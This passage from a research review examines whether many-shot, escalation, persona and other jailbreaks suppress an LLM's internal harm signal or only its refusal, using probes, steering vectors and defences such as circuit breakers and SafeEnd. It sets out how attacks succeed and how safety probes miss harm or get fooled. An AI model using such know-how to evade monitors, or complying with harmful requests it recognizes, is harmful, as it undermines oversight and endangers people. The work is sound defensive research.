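| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 24% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 98% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18% | 94% | 76% |

Subtracting the execution axis disabled refusal in all three models, as the hypothesis predicts, but subtracting the recognition axis worked even better in Mistral and Qwen. Wu and colleagues describe the recognition intervention as failing on Qwen. That description fits their other set of requests, where the intervention succeeded 44% of the time, much better than it fits this one. Refusal in these two models appears to depend heavily on recognition, so a jailbreak that weakened the harm signal could succeed without changing the refusal mechanism.

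### Jailbreaks that weaken the harm signal

Many ordinary jailbreaks seem to weaken a model's encoding of harmfulness. Earlier work had found that Vicuna, an open chat model, could still distinguish harmful from harmless instructions under two types of jailbreak. To test whether this held more widely, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts.

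To get a harm direction, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one that kept most of the words and the sentence structure. They averaged the difference between the two versions' hidden states at the last token of the instruction. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the hidden states of successful jailbreak prompts.

Jailbreaks lowered the harm signal, measured by similarity, in most of the models. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B, another open chat model. The size of the drop did not track how often a jailbreak succeeded. Asking for the answer as a poem caused one of the largest drops but succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B, while several other jailbreak types succeeded on more than 80%. On Qwen1.5 14B, a jailbreak that succeeded about 96% of the time lowered the harm signal relatively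 little.

A second experiment tested whether the weaker signal helps to cause the harmful answer. For each type of jailbreak, Ball and colleagues computed a "jailbreak vector", the average change that the jailbreak makes to a request's hidden state. They subtracted it while the model processed successful jailbreaks of other types. Then they repeated this after removing the part of the vector that lay along the harm direction, so that subtracting it would no longer restore the harm signal. The figures are the shares of jailbreaks that still worked, starting from 100%:

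| Model | Full vector subtracted | Harm part removed first | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

A random vector of the same length stops some jailbreaks just by adding noise, so the last column is the baseline. In Vicuna 13B, the full vector beat the random one by 64 percentage points, but by only 18 after the harm part was removed, so most of its effect came from restoring the harm signal. In Qwen1.5 about half of the effect did, and in MPT almost none. These proportions are rough because the results varied widely between types of jailbreak, but the difference between Vicuna and MPT is too large to dismiss.

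Some of the apparent loss of harmfulness that Ball and colleagues measured may have been a loss of refusal. They validated their harm direction by adding it to harmless questions and getting refusals, but the reply inversion task shows that a refusal direction would pass that test too. Their models also refused most of the harmful requests when no jailbreak was present, so the direction could contain some refusal signal. They also tried averaging the direction over every token of the instruction to try to capture more of the harm itself. The conclusions were similar, but the drops were smaller in every model except MPT.

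Zhao and colleagues' results and Ball and colleagues' results conflict less than they seem to. The belief scores show which side of the boundary between harmful and harmless a request falls on, while Ball and colleagues measured how far the request moved. A jailbreak can push a request much of the way towards the harmless cluster and still leave it on the harmful side. A detector would catch that request, but the weakened signal might not trigger a refusal. The models also differ, and Vicuna had much weaker safety training than the Llama models.

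All of this evidence comes from short prompts. Zhao and colleagues established the two positions on plain requests, and their jailbreaks were single prompts. Ball and colleagues excluded jailbreaks that need several turns, and they say many-shot contexts may work by a distinctly different process.

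## Does a probe read the final request or the text around it?

A probe that scores a many-shot context as harmful may be responding to the examples rather than the final request. If so, a high score followed by a harmful answer does not show that the model recognized the final request as harmful and complied anyway.

A probe that reads the hidden state at the last token of the request may still detect the examples before it, because that state can contain information about the examples as well as the meaning of the request.

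### Crossing the history with the request

A two-by-two design tests whether a probe reads the final request or the text around it. Researchers write a harmful history and a harmless one of the same length and format. They end each history once with a harmful request and once with a harmless request on the same topic, which gives four prompts. The scores below, for three hypothetical probes, are invented.

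| Invented prompt | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful history, harmful request | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Harmful history, harmless request | 1.5 | 5.5 | −3.5 |
| Harmless history, harmful request | 6.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Harmless history, harmless request | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Probes A and B look identical on the first prompt alone. Making the final request harmless while keeping the harmful history lowers A's score by 4.5 and B's by 0.5. Changing the history moves A's score by 0.5 and B's by 4.0, which shows that A tracks the request and B tracks the history.

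Probe C could mislead in the other direction. Its score for the harmful request is 6.5 after the harmless history but only 1.5 after the harmful one, which looks like recognition failure. However, the score for the harmless request drops by the same amount, so the gap between the two requests stays at 5.0 and the hidden states still distinguish them. If a study follows only a harmful request as the context grows, as *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* does, its results could reflect either such a shift or a real loss of the distinction. The shift could still affect whether the model refuses if refusal depends on the absolute level of the signal.

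The best measure of recognition is therefore the gap between a probe's scores on a harmful and a harmless request after the same harmful history. Chowdhury and colleagues used a similar design for roleplay jailbreaks. They wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and tested each request with and without the same roleplay text around it. A neutral history controls for length but not for harmful content. Husieva and Alvarez (2026) used this kind of history in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, where they placed harmless filler turns before some requests.

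Work on prompt injection shows how badly a probe can do without such controls. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tested probes for hidden instructions on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of 0.97 or higher on the usual test, but a classifier that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached 0.91 to 0.98.

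Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the injected text. The probes still flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases. They flagged 98% of cases where a harmless notice in the same format replaced the attack. Adding both kinds of harmless case to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%, and the probes still caught nearly all attacks. In applications new to the probes, false alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold the retrained probes caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

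### Text before the request and text after it

A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so text placed before a request can change all of the request's hidden states, while text added after it cannot change any of them.

Suppose an attacker adds a jailbreak suffix to a harmful request, and a researcher reads the harm signal at the last token before the suffix. The model computes the same activations there with or without the suffix, so this reading can't show whether the model resists the suffix. The researcher has to read a later position, such as the end of the suffix.

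A harm signal that persists when 256 harmful dialogues precede the request is much better evidence, because any of those dialogues could have altered the signal. But the request's hidden states can also pick up harmfulness from the dialogues, so this evidence needs the two-by-two control.

A harmful request can be hard to detect from later tokens. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) examines prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the assistant's answer. At the last token of such a prompt, the hidden states resemble those of harmless compliance, even though the harmful request appears earlier in the input. A probe that reads only that token could miss a harm signal that remains intact at the tokens of the request.

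A suffix can also make harm easier to detect. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) proposes adding a 29-token instruction asking the model to classify the message, then reading the probe at the end of that instruction. This improved detection on benchmarks not used to train the probe. The improvement must come from computation at the added tokens, so the result, like self-classification, shows what the model can work out about the request when prompted.

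Token order also casts doubt on the explanation for one defence. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* adds an exchange in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. With 32 harmful examples in the context, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63.5% of the time on one benchmark. Placing the refusal at the start of the context lowered this only to 58.0%, but placing it after the final request lowered it to 4.2%. According to the paper, the added exchange pulls the request's representation back to where the model refuses. But an exchange placed after the request can't change the representation at the request's own tokens, so the harm signal there is unchanged and the defence must work through later tokens.

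### Probes that learn wording

Even on short prompts, a probe can separate harmful from harmless requests by their wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new requests from the same datasets as the training requests. But they recognized at most 43% of the requests in two other sets of harmful requests, and for some models almost none.

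Further tests showed that the probes relied partly on sentence structure and alarming words. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets. GPT-4o then rewrote harmful requests to make them harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these as harmful. After GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

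Every example in a many-shot context contains these cues. If they affect the hidden state at the final request, a probe that depends on them could give a high score regardless of that request's content.

The failures don't show that the models lack a representation of harm, because a probe may learn an easy cue even when a better one is available. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) found evidence of this in five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, Schwarz computed a difference-of-means direction from 100 harmful and 100 ordinary harmless requests, and set a threshold intended to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. Schwarz then applied these probes, unchanged, to 70 pairs of requests, each pair on a single topic. One request in each pair sought harmful help and the other sought help with legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help adapting a malicious program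 for an attack, and the other for help analysing it during an authorized investigation.

The probes' AUROCs fell from at least 0.996 on ordinary requests to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. The probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, including 69 of 70 on Llama-3.1-8B. Other types of classifier, trained on the same ordinary requests, blocked far fewer harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

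The same difference-of-means probes blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, the test set with alarming words on which Wang and colleagues' probes did badly. Some probe designs evidently depend on alarming words more than others. But a probe that passes this test may still fail to separate a harmful request from a harmless one on the same topic, so the harmful and harmless requests in a two-by-two design need to match closely.

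Training probes on the matched pairs raised AUROC to 0.98 or higher in the three models that Schwarz tested this way. The hidden states therefore already contained the distinction, though the original probes could not use it well. Some of the distinction was also present in the wording, since a classifier given only words and word pairs reached 0.955 after training on the matched pairs. However, text-only classifiers trained on the ordinary requests scored just 0.54 and 0.57 on the matched pairs, close to chance. The original probes did clearly better, so they had detected something beyond vocabulary.

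### Detectors that ignore half of the input

A detector can also score well while ignoring part of the text that should decide its answer. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) audited detectors that check whether a case breaks a written rule. For example, a rule might require a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the case might describe a company that kept it for 400 days.

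Their own probe, on the small model Llama-3.2-1B, had an AUROC of 0.952 when the input included the correct rule. They then refitted the probe in two other conditions, one with the rule deleted and one with a rule from an unrelated field in its place, and the AUROC was 0.955 in both. The probe had learned to recognize cases that sound like violations, whatever the rule was.

To test whether detectors could combine a rule with a case, the researchers wrote 200 sets of two rules and two cases. Each case broke one rule and complied with the other, so neither the rule nor the case alone was enough to determine the answer. The original probe and the specialized safety classifiers scored between 0.50 and 0.54. Probes trained on these examples reached 0.67 at best. A language model that reasoned step by step before judging reached 0.85 on a sample of 40 sets, so the task was solvable.

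The correct answers depended on comparing numbers, which may be harder for a probe than recognizing a request for a bomb. The result may therefore be too pessimistic for many-shot contexts, where the final request is usually explicit. It is more relevant to escalation contexts, where a detector has to combine the last message with the history. Because that history matters, researchers running a two-by-two study of escalation can't always label the final message as harmful or harmless on its own.

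### Very long inputs

Length can make a probe fail even when the surrounding text is harmless. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's attempts to use the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For the long tests, they combined harmful and harmless requests with large amounts of computer code. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained all but one of the probes below only on shorter inputs.

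| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-window attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The linear probe scores every token and takes the average, so harmless text can dilute a harmful request. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 4, and the probe flags any input that averages above zero. On its own, the request averages 4 and is flagged. Among 19,980 harmless tokens that each score −1, the average falls to −0.995 and the probe doesn't flag the input, even though the request's own tokens still score 4. The attention probe gives more weight to the tokens it treats as important, but it still averages over the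 whole input.

MultiMax avoids dilution by using the highest-scoring token for each of its heads, but this makes false alarms more likely in long inputs. If one harmless token in 100,000 crossed the threshold, a 1,000-token input would have about a 1% chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token input would contain about nine such tokens. As a compromise, the rolling-window probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so a single stray token has less influence and distant text cannot dilute the score.

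All these probes used hidden states from the same model. The linear probe missed almost every long attack, but the harm signal was still present, because other probes found it. The 20-head MultiMax probe flagged most of the harmless long inputs, even though none contained a harmful request. A probe's score, low or high, is therefore weak evidence of whether the model recognized a harmful request.

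If a probe uses the highest score in a many-shot context, that score could come from anywhere in the examples. The probe might then correctly detect harmful material in the input without showing that the model recognized the final request.

Training the attention probe on long inputs also worked well, but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Better designs alone did not solve the other problems. The rolling-window probe that the researchers chose for further tests missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless conversations about security, even though its training data included both kinds of conversation. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data to work across different kinds of input.

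Finding the harmful part of a long input also requires suitable training labels. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained probes on records of agents at work, using the hidden states of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model. Some probes were trained with one label for the whole record, and others with a separate label for each request, action or explanation. Probes trained with single labels were better at detecting records that contained harm somewhere, while those trained with separate labels were better at locating it.

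In the same study, detection weakened when more text preceded the passage. But the passages also differed in content, so Alfano and colleagues do not attribute the decline to length alone.

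## Does the harm signal survive many harmful examples?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have come closest to testing this, in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They tracked the hidden state of a harmful request while increasing the number of harmful examples before it from 1 to 16. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the state moved from the region of harmful requests to the region of harmless ones. However, the researchers probably read the state at a position that reflects refusal more than harm, so the shift may not mean that the models stopped recognizing the request as harmful.

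### The drift

Chen and colleagues first mapped harmful and harmless requests. They took the hidden states of prompts from both groups, with each prompt run on its own, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They used the top two directions as the map's axes and expected them to separate the groups, because the groups differed mainly in harmfulness.

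Chen and colleagues then plotted the harmful request's final-token state on the map after different numbers of examples. With one example, the points clustered among the harmful prompts. They moved progressively farther away with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and with 16 they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. Chen and colleagues describe the movement as nearly linear and infer that each example shifts the state slightly in the same direction.

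In a prompt with chat formatting, the final token is the last template token before the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that the model's states at that token group by what it is about to do, whereas its states at the end of the request group by harmfulness. The same drift could therefore occur in a model that still recognizes the harm but becomes steadily more inclined to answer. Chen and colleagues don't separate the two possibilities, because they treat the harmful region of the map as the region that triggers refusal. If they left out the template, so that the final token was the end of the request, the drift would be better evidence of a fading harm signal.

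Even then, the map doesn't include a harmless request after the same examples, and one might have moved just as far. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes such a shift in a version of Llama 3 8B. During fine-tuning, the model's harmful and harmless responses both moved down a fixed probe's scale. The average score for harmful responses crossed the probe's threshold, and the probe stopped flagging them. Placing sixteen harmless examples before the request would be another useful comparison, since any long text there might move the request away from prompts that stood alone.

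The request also drifts faster than the model's behaviour changes. With 16 examples, the request had moved completely to the harmless side of the map. With 32, Qwen still resisted most attacks, which succeeded 22% of the time according to the paper's discussion of longer contexts, or 39.5% according to its main results table. The request on the map may have been easier to jailbreak than most, but the mismatch is a reason to doubt that the map closely tracks either harm or refusal.

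### Examples as a form of training

Chen and colleagues explain the drift as *implicit fine-tuning*. On this account, harmful examples change the model's computation much as training on them would, but its parameters stay the same and the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the context.

Suppose an attacker could train the model on $N$ harmful questions and answers. For each example $i$, the loss $L_i$ measures how unlikely the model finds the harmful answer. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L_i$ is the direction in which changing the parameters $\theta$ would raise that loss fastest, so training takes a step the opposite way. Chen and colleagues estimate how such a step would move the state $Z(x)$ of a request $x$:

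$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta L_i.$$

Here $\nabla_\theta Z(x)$ describes how the state responds to small changes in the parameters, and $\eta$ is the step size. Each term in the sum is the movement that training on one example would cause, and the formula averages these movements.

The derivation assumes much of what it is meant to show. It defines the shifted state as the state after a training step on the examples, then approximates that state. This leaves open whether a model reaches the same state by reading the examples. For that link, Chen and colleagues rely on earlier work that rewrites the effect of context on an MLP as a small change to the MLP's weights, but such a change need not point in the direction of harmful training. Training a copy of the model on the same 16 examples and checking whether the request's state moves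 the same way would test this directly, but they report no such comparison.

The formula also fails to predict that the drift grows with the number of examples. For example, a model might have one parameter, with a state that rises by 2 for each unit of the parameter, a gradient of −3 for every example, and an $\eta$ of 0.1. One example then moves the state by 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6. Sixteen such examples also move it by 0.6, because the formula divides by $N$. Without that division, 16 examples would move it by 9.6, as a steady drift requires, and 256 would move it by 153.6, but the approximation is valid only for small changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out some architectural details and the effects of particular safety training methods.

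Even if the account is right, it doesn't imply that the model stops recognizing harm. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal largely survived real fine-tuning on harmful instructions. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern after training on harmless data, in models including Llama-3.1-8B. It compares how far apart a probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests are, relative to their spread, before and after training.

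A probe fitted before the training still separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before when applied at the request. At the last template token, it kept only 38% of its separation in the models whose refusal had weakened. A probe refitted to each of those models kept 67%, so part of the apparent loss came from a change in how the model encoded the difference. Some of the loss was unrelated to harm, since a probe for request length kept only 58% of its separation at the same token. The harmful and harmless requests came from different sources, so the probes may have relied partly on style.

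If many-shot contexts act like fine-tuning, the best guess from these results is that harm stays readable at the request while the signal just before the answer weakens. Chen and colleagues' theory is therefore at least as consistent with the model disregarding harm as with the model failing to recognize it.

### Examples as evidence

In a rival account, the examples serve as evidence about how the model should behave. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) develop this account for models that accept images as well as text in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. They suppose that a safety-trained model has a safe mode $s$ and a harmful mode $h$, and that training makes the harmful mode unlikely without removing it. Each harmful example then makes the harmful mode more likely.

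If the harmful mode starts with probability $\lambda$, Bayes' rule gives its odds after $k$ examples as

$$\text{odds}_k = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\times r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_k.$$

Each $r_i$ is the probability of example $i$ under the harmful mode divided by its probability under the safe mode, given the earlier examples. A harmful answer from the assistant is much more likely under the harmful mode, so it raises the odds of that mode, while a safe answer lowers them.

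Suppose the odds start at 1 to 64, a probability of 1.5%, and each harmful example doubles them. After three examples the odds are 1 to 8, or 11%. After six they are even, and after nine they are 8 to 1, or 89%. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off.

Zhang and colleagues tested up to 12 examples. These are the success rates of their text attacks on three of the seven models:

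| Harmful examples | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.5% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 29.2% | 37.6% |
| 8 | 53.1% | 35.7% | 40.1% |
| 12 | 61.7% | 46.9% | 50.5% |

The researchers also altered the inputs, including the final request, with a separate adversarial method, so the rates are not comparable with those for ordinary many-shot contexts. These alterations help explain why attacks often succeeded with no examples.

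Success also rose with the share of harmful examples when the total was fixed at eight, as the account predicts. A formula fitted to some test conditions predicted success rates in the others with an average error of about 3 percentage points. But the formula had separate terms for the number of examples, the share that were harmful, their variety and the strength of the adversarial changes, so its accuracy only indirectly supports the idea of two modes.

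The simplest version of the account, in which every example carries equal weight, fits the table poorly. For GPT-5.4, the first four examples multiplied the odds of a successful attack by 3.4. At that rate, the next eight should have multiplied the odds by about 11.5, but the actual increase was only 2.1-fold. The other two models in the table show the same slowdown.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for this by letting evidence accumulate more slowly as examples are added. They worked with text alone, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. The examples showed an assistant answering yes or no to statements in a way that fitted a persona, such as a psychopathic one. They modelled the logarithm of the odds that the model would adopt the persona as

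$$\log(\text{odds}) = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the starting level, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set how much each one adds. The term $a\,m$ is the effect of steering the hidden states with strength $m$. With invented values of $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the odds become even at 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds brings this down to four.

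The formula's predictions for conditions left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues show that examples and steering can combine simply in Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which Chen and colleagues found their drift. However, they used yes-or-no questions about personality, which don't test whether a model recognizes a harmful request.

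The evidence account also has no variable for whether the model recognizes the harm. Its equations would be the same whether a model in the harmful mode registered the harm completely or not at all. Zhang and colleagues examined hidden states from Qwen3-VL-8B's responses and found that two clusters described them better than one, three or four. But refusals and helpful answers are very different texts, so two clusters are unsurprising whether or not the model recognizes the harm.

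The drift is consistent with both accounts, because growing evidence for a harmful mode could also move the final token's state a little with each example. Neither account easily explains why the order of examples would matter. The fine-tuning formula is a sum and the evidence formula is a product, so if each example has a fixed weight, both give the same result in any order. Yet Dai and Patel found that moving the same harmful examples away from the request lowered compliance by up to 35 percentage points, which conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' argument that only the accumulated evidence matters, wherever it appears.

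### A refusal after the request

Chen and colleagues based a defence called SafeEnd on their account. After the user's request, it adds one fixed exchange in which someone asks how to get past security checks and the assistant refuses. They reason that this refusal should counteract harmful examples that push the model towards answering.

They tested many-shot attacks on two standard sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. These are the attack success rates in their main results, which they label as using 32 examples:

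| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, SafeEnd | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 74.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 43.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

The baselines for the two open models are uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, 39.5% is Qwen's rate at 256 examples, and 63.5% is Llama's peak rate, at 64 examples. The defence still looks effective, since the attack success rate stayed at about 4% or lower from 32 to 256 examples in the four models tested at those lengths, including Llama and Qwen. An older defence that inserts ten safe examples lowered Llama's HarmBench rate only to 55%.

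SafeEnd reduced the success rate of two multi-turn attacks to zero on all four models and both sets of requests. Without it, one of those attacks had succeeded against GPT-4o every time on AdvBench. A result this uniform needs replication, especially since SafeEnd did slightly worse against the many-shot attacks it was designed for.

SafeEnd could not restore a harm signal that had disappeared from the request's hidden states, because text added later cannot change those states. Chen and colleagues also report no hidden states with the defence on, so there is no test of whether the state moves back even at the new final token.

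With SafeEnd, Llama evidently still read the earlier request and treated harmless requests differently from harmful ones. It refused 9.2% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest, compared with 9.0% without SafeEnd, and its scores on mathematics and other ordinary tasks hardly changed. These results count against the simple explanation that the model copies the most recent example and refuses everything.

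So the harmful examples had probably not destroyed the information needed to recognize the request as harmful. The model could still use that information at later tokens, either by drawing on a harm signal already present at the request or by working out that the request was harmful once the added refusal made this relevant. The first possibility fits disregard. The second is compatible with a recognition failure that can be repaired by a reminder, much like the written warnings in Anthropic's experiments.

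The XSTest result is incomplete because Chen and colleagues don't report refusal rates for harmless requests that come after harmful examples. If the model answered the harmless requests while refusing harmful ones in the same context, copying would no longer be a plausible explanation. Researchers could also run this test on commercial models, since it doesn't require access to hidden states.

### The missing measurement

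To find out whether the harm signal survives, researchers would have to measure it at the instruction-end position. They could place matched harmful and harmless requests after the same harmful examples, increase the number of examples from 0 to 256, and track the gap between the two requests' harm scores. They could also track the refusal signal at the response-start position in the same runs.

If the harm gap closed as refusal weakened, that would support the view that the model had stopped recognizing harmful requests, while a gap that stayed wide would support the view that it recognized them but answered anyway. A gap that closed only after the model had begun to answer could not explain why it started. A probe trained on short prompts might also miss a harm signal that had changed form, so researchers would need to train a second probe on requests that follow harmful examples and test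 it on new requests of the same kind.

No published study appears to have made this measurement on many-shot contexts. It should take fairly little extra work, since Chen and colleagues used open models and the main additions would be another token position and a set of harmless requests.

Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied attention heads in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* and found that some safety-related activity persists when jailbreaks succeed. They included many-shot contexts but pooled them with three other kinds of attack and reported no separate results. They kept only requests that a model refused without an attack and answered under one, which left 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B, 176 for Llama-3-8B and 40 for Llama-3-70B. They don't say how many of these were many-shot, so the pooled result could come entirely from the other attacks.

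Chua and colleagues measured the harm and refusal signals at the right two positions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but they tested three jailbreaks that don't rely on many harmful examples. Assigning the model an unrestricted persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Hiding the request in code suppressed both signals. Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal, while the refusal signal stayed high even though the model answered.

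The persona attack is probably the best guide to many-shot attacks, because both can leave the harmful request's wording unchanged and rely on the text around it, whereas the other two attacks disguise the request itself. If many-shot attacks affect the harm signal the same way the persona attack does, the signal would survive many harmful examples. But a persona is a short instruction, and hundreds of compliant answers might affect the request's hidden states differently.

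## Does the harm signal survive gradual escalation?

Researchers have looked for the harm signal more directly in escalation contexts than in many-shot contexts, but the two most relevant studies seem to disagree. In July 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that a model's harmful answer looks more harmless internally when more of the conversation precedes it, which suggests that the model fails to recognize the harm. In September 2026, Husieva and Alvarez reported that harmful conversations become easier to distinguish from harmless ones in later turns, which suggests that the model recognizes the harm but disregards it.

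Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's answer with probes trained on single exchanges, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the user's messages and got their clearest results from directions computed on whole conversations.

### Reading the answer

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, studied Crescendo, an escalation method in which each message seems harmless and builds on the model's earlier replies. They tested the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version that other researchers had hardened with *circuit breakers*. This is a kind of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's hidden states when it handles harmful content, so that it can't go on to write it. For harmful examples, training minimizes

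$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{original}},\, h_{\text{hardened}})\big),$$

where the two vectors are the original and hardened models' hidden states for the same text. The loss reaches zero when the vectors are at right angles. A second loss keeps the hidden states for harmless text close to what they were. When the circuit breakers work, the model may produce gibberish instead of a harmful answer.

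Circuit breakers did little to stop escalation. In automated tests on ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns per attempt, Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the model with circuit breakers. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks that were new to the model. The comparison is rough, since the attacks differed and a language model judged the Crescendo results. The effect of circuit breakers varied by goal. Crescendo's success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for instructions on making a petrol bomb, but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for converting a firearm to fully automatic fire.

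The automated judge's verdicts on what counted as a success didn't always match the researchers' own, so they carried out five successful attacks by hand for the internal measurements. They kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it, from the last user message alone to the full history. Any change in the model's hidden states on that answer therefore had to come from the earlier text.

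The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to classify each token of an answer, using answers from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. The probes had test accuracies of 0.997 on the original model and 0.999 on the hardened one. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers split the data by token, so tokens from the same answer could appear in both the training and test sets.

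In both models, the share of answer tokens that the probes classified as harmful tended to fall as the researchers included more turns. The sharpest drop usually came when they added one earlier turn. The exception was the firearm conversation, which the researchers suggest may have been too different from the harmful examples in the training data. With the full conversation included, the share was low. It rose considerably when the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct harmful request and kept the answer the same.

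Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model keeps answering because no single message is explicitly harmful, so its hidden states stay in a region typical of harmless text. On this account, by the last turn the model has all the context it needs to write the harmful answer but still represents that answer as harmless.

This explanation is incomplete, because the last message also lacked explicit harm when it stood alone, yet the probes then classified more of the answer as harmful. The earlier turns must therefore affect the classification in some other way. They may supply an innocent setting, such as a history lesson, that makes the same words seem less harmful. Or probes trained on single exchanges may be less accurate on conversations of any kind. Placing the harmful answer after unrelated harmless turns would help to separate these possibilities. The researchers acknowledge that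 their probes may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness between the training data and Crescendo conversations.

They also tested whether it matters who appears to have written the earlier replies. When they pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, the share of harmful tokens was nearly the same, and the hardened model still gave a harmful answer in four of the five cases. Escalation evidently doesn't depend on the model treating the earlier replies as its own. If earlier concessions encourage further ones, as Salmani and Lewis suggest, their text alone may be enough.

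In another variant, the researchers stopped the final answer from attending to the model's earlier replies. The share of harmful tokens then rose in some conversations, so the earlier replies had been making the answer look more harmless. It hardly changed in others, where the researchers suspect the user's messages had most of the influence.

### Reading the request

Husieva and Alvarez studied many more conversations, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They generated attacks with Crescendo and two other automated frameworks, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. ActorAttack approaches a harmful goal through a network of characters connected to it, and X-Teaming uses several AI agents to plan and carry out a strategy. Each framework made 20 attempts at every goal, with at most ten turns per attempt. Following Zhao and colleagues, they read the harm signal at the last token of the user's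 message.

In an escalating conversation, the harm may lie in the current message, in the earlier turns or only in their combination. To separate these sources, Husieva and Alvarez gave the models four kinds of input:

| Input | What the model receives | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | The conversation up to the current message | The combined effect of message and history |
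| No context | The current message alone | Harm in the message itself |
| Neutral context | The original harmful request after harmless filler turns | The effect of coming late in a conversation |
| Compressed context | The whole conversation as one user message | The effect of boundaries between turns |

They then computed several harm directions, each from the difference between harmful and harmless cases. One came from requests presented alone, another from the same requests after filler turns, and a third from the final messages of attacks and harmless conversations. They computed the directions on one set of goals and tested them on another.

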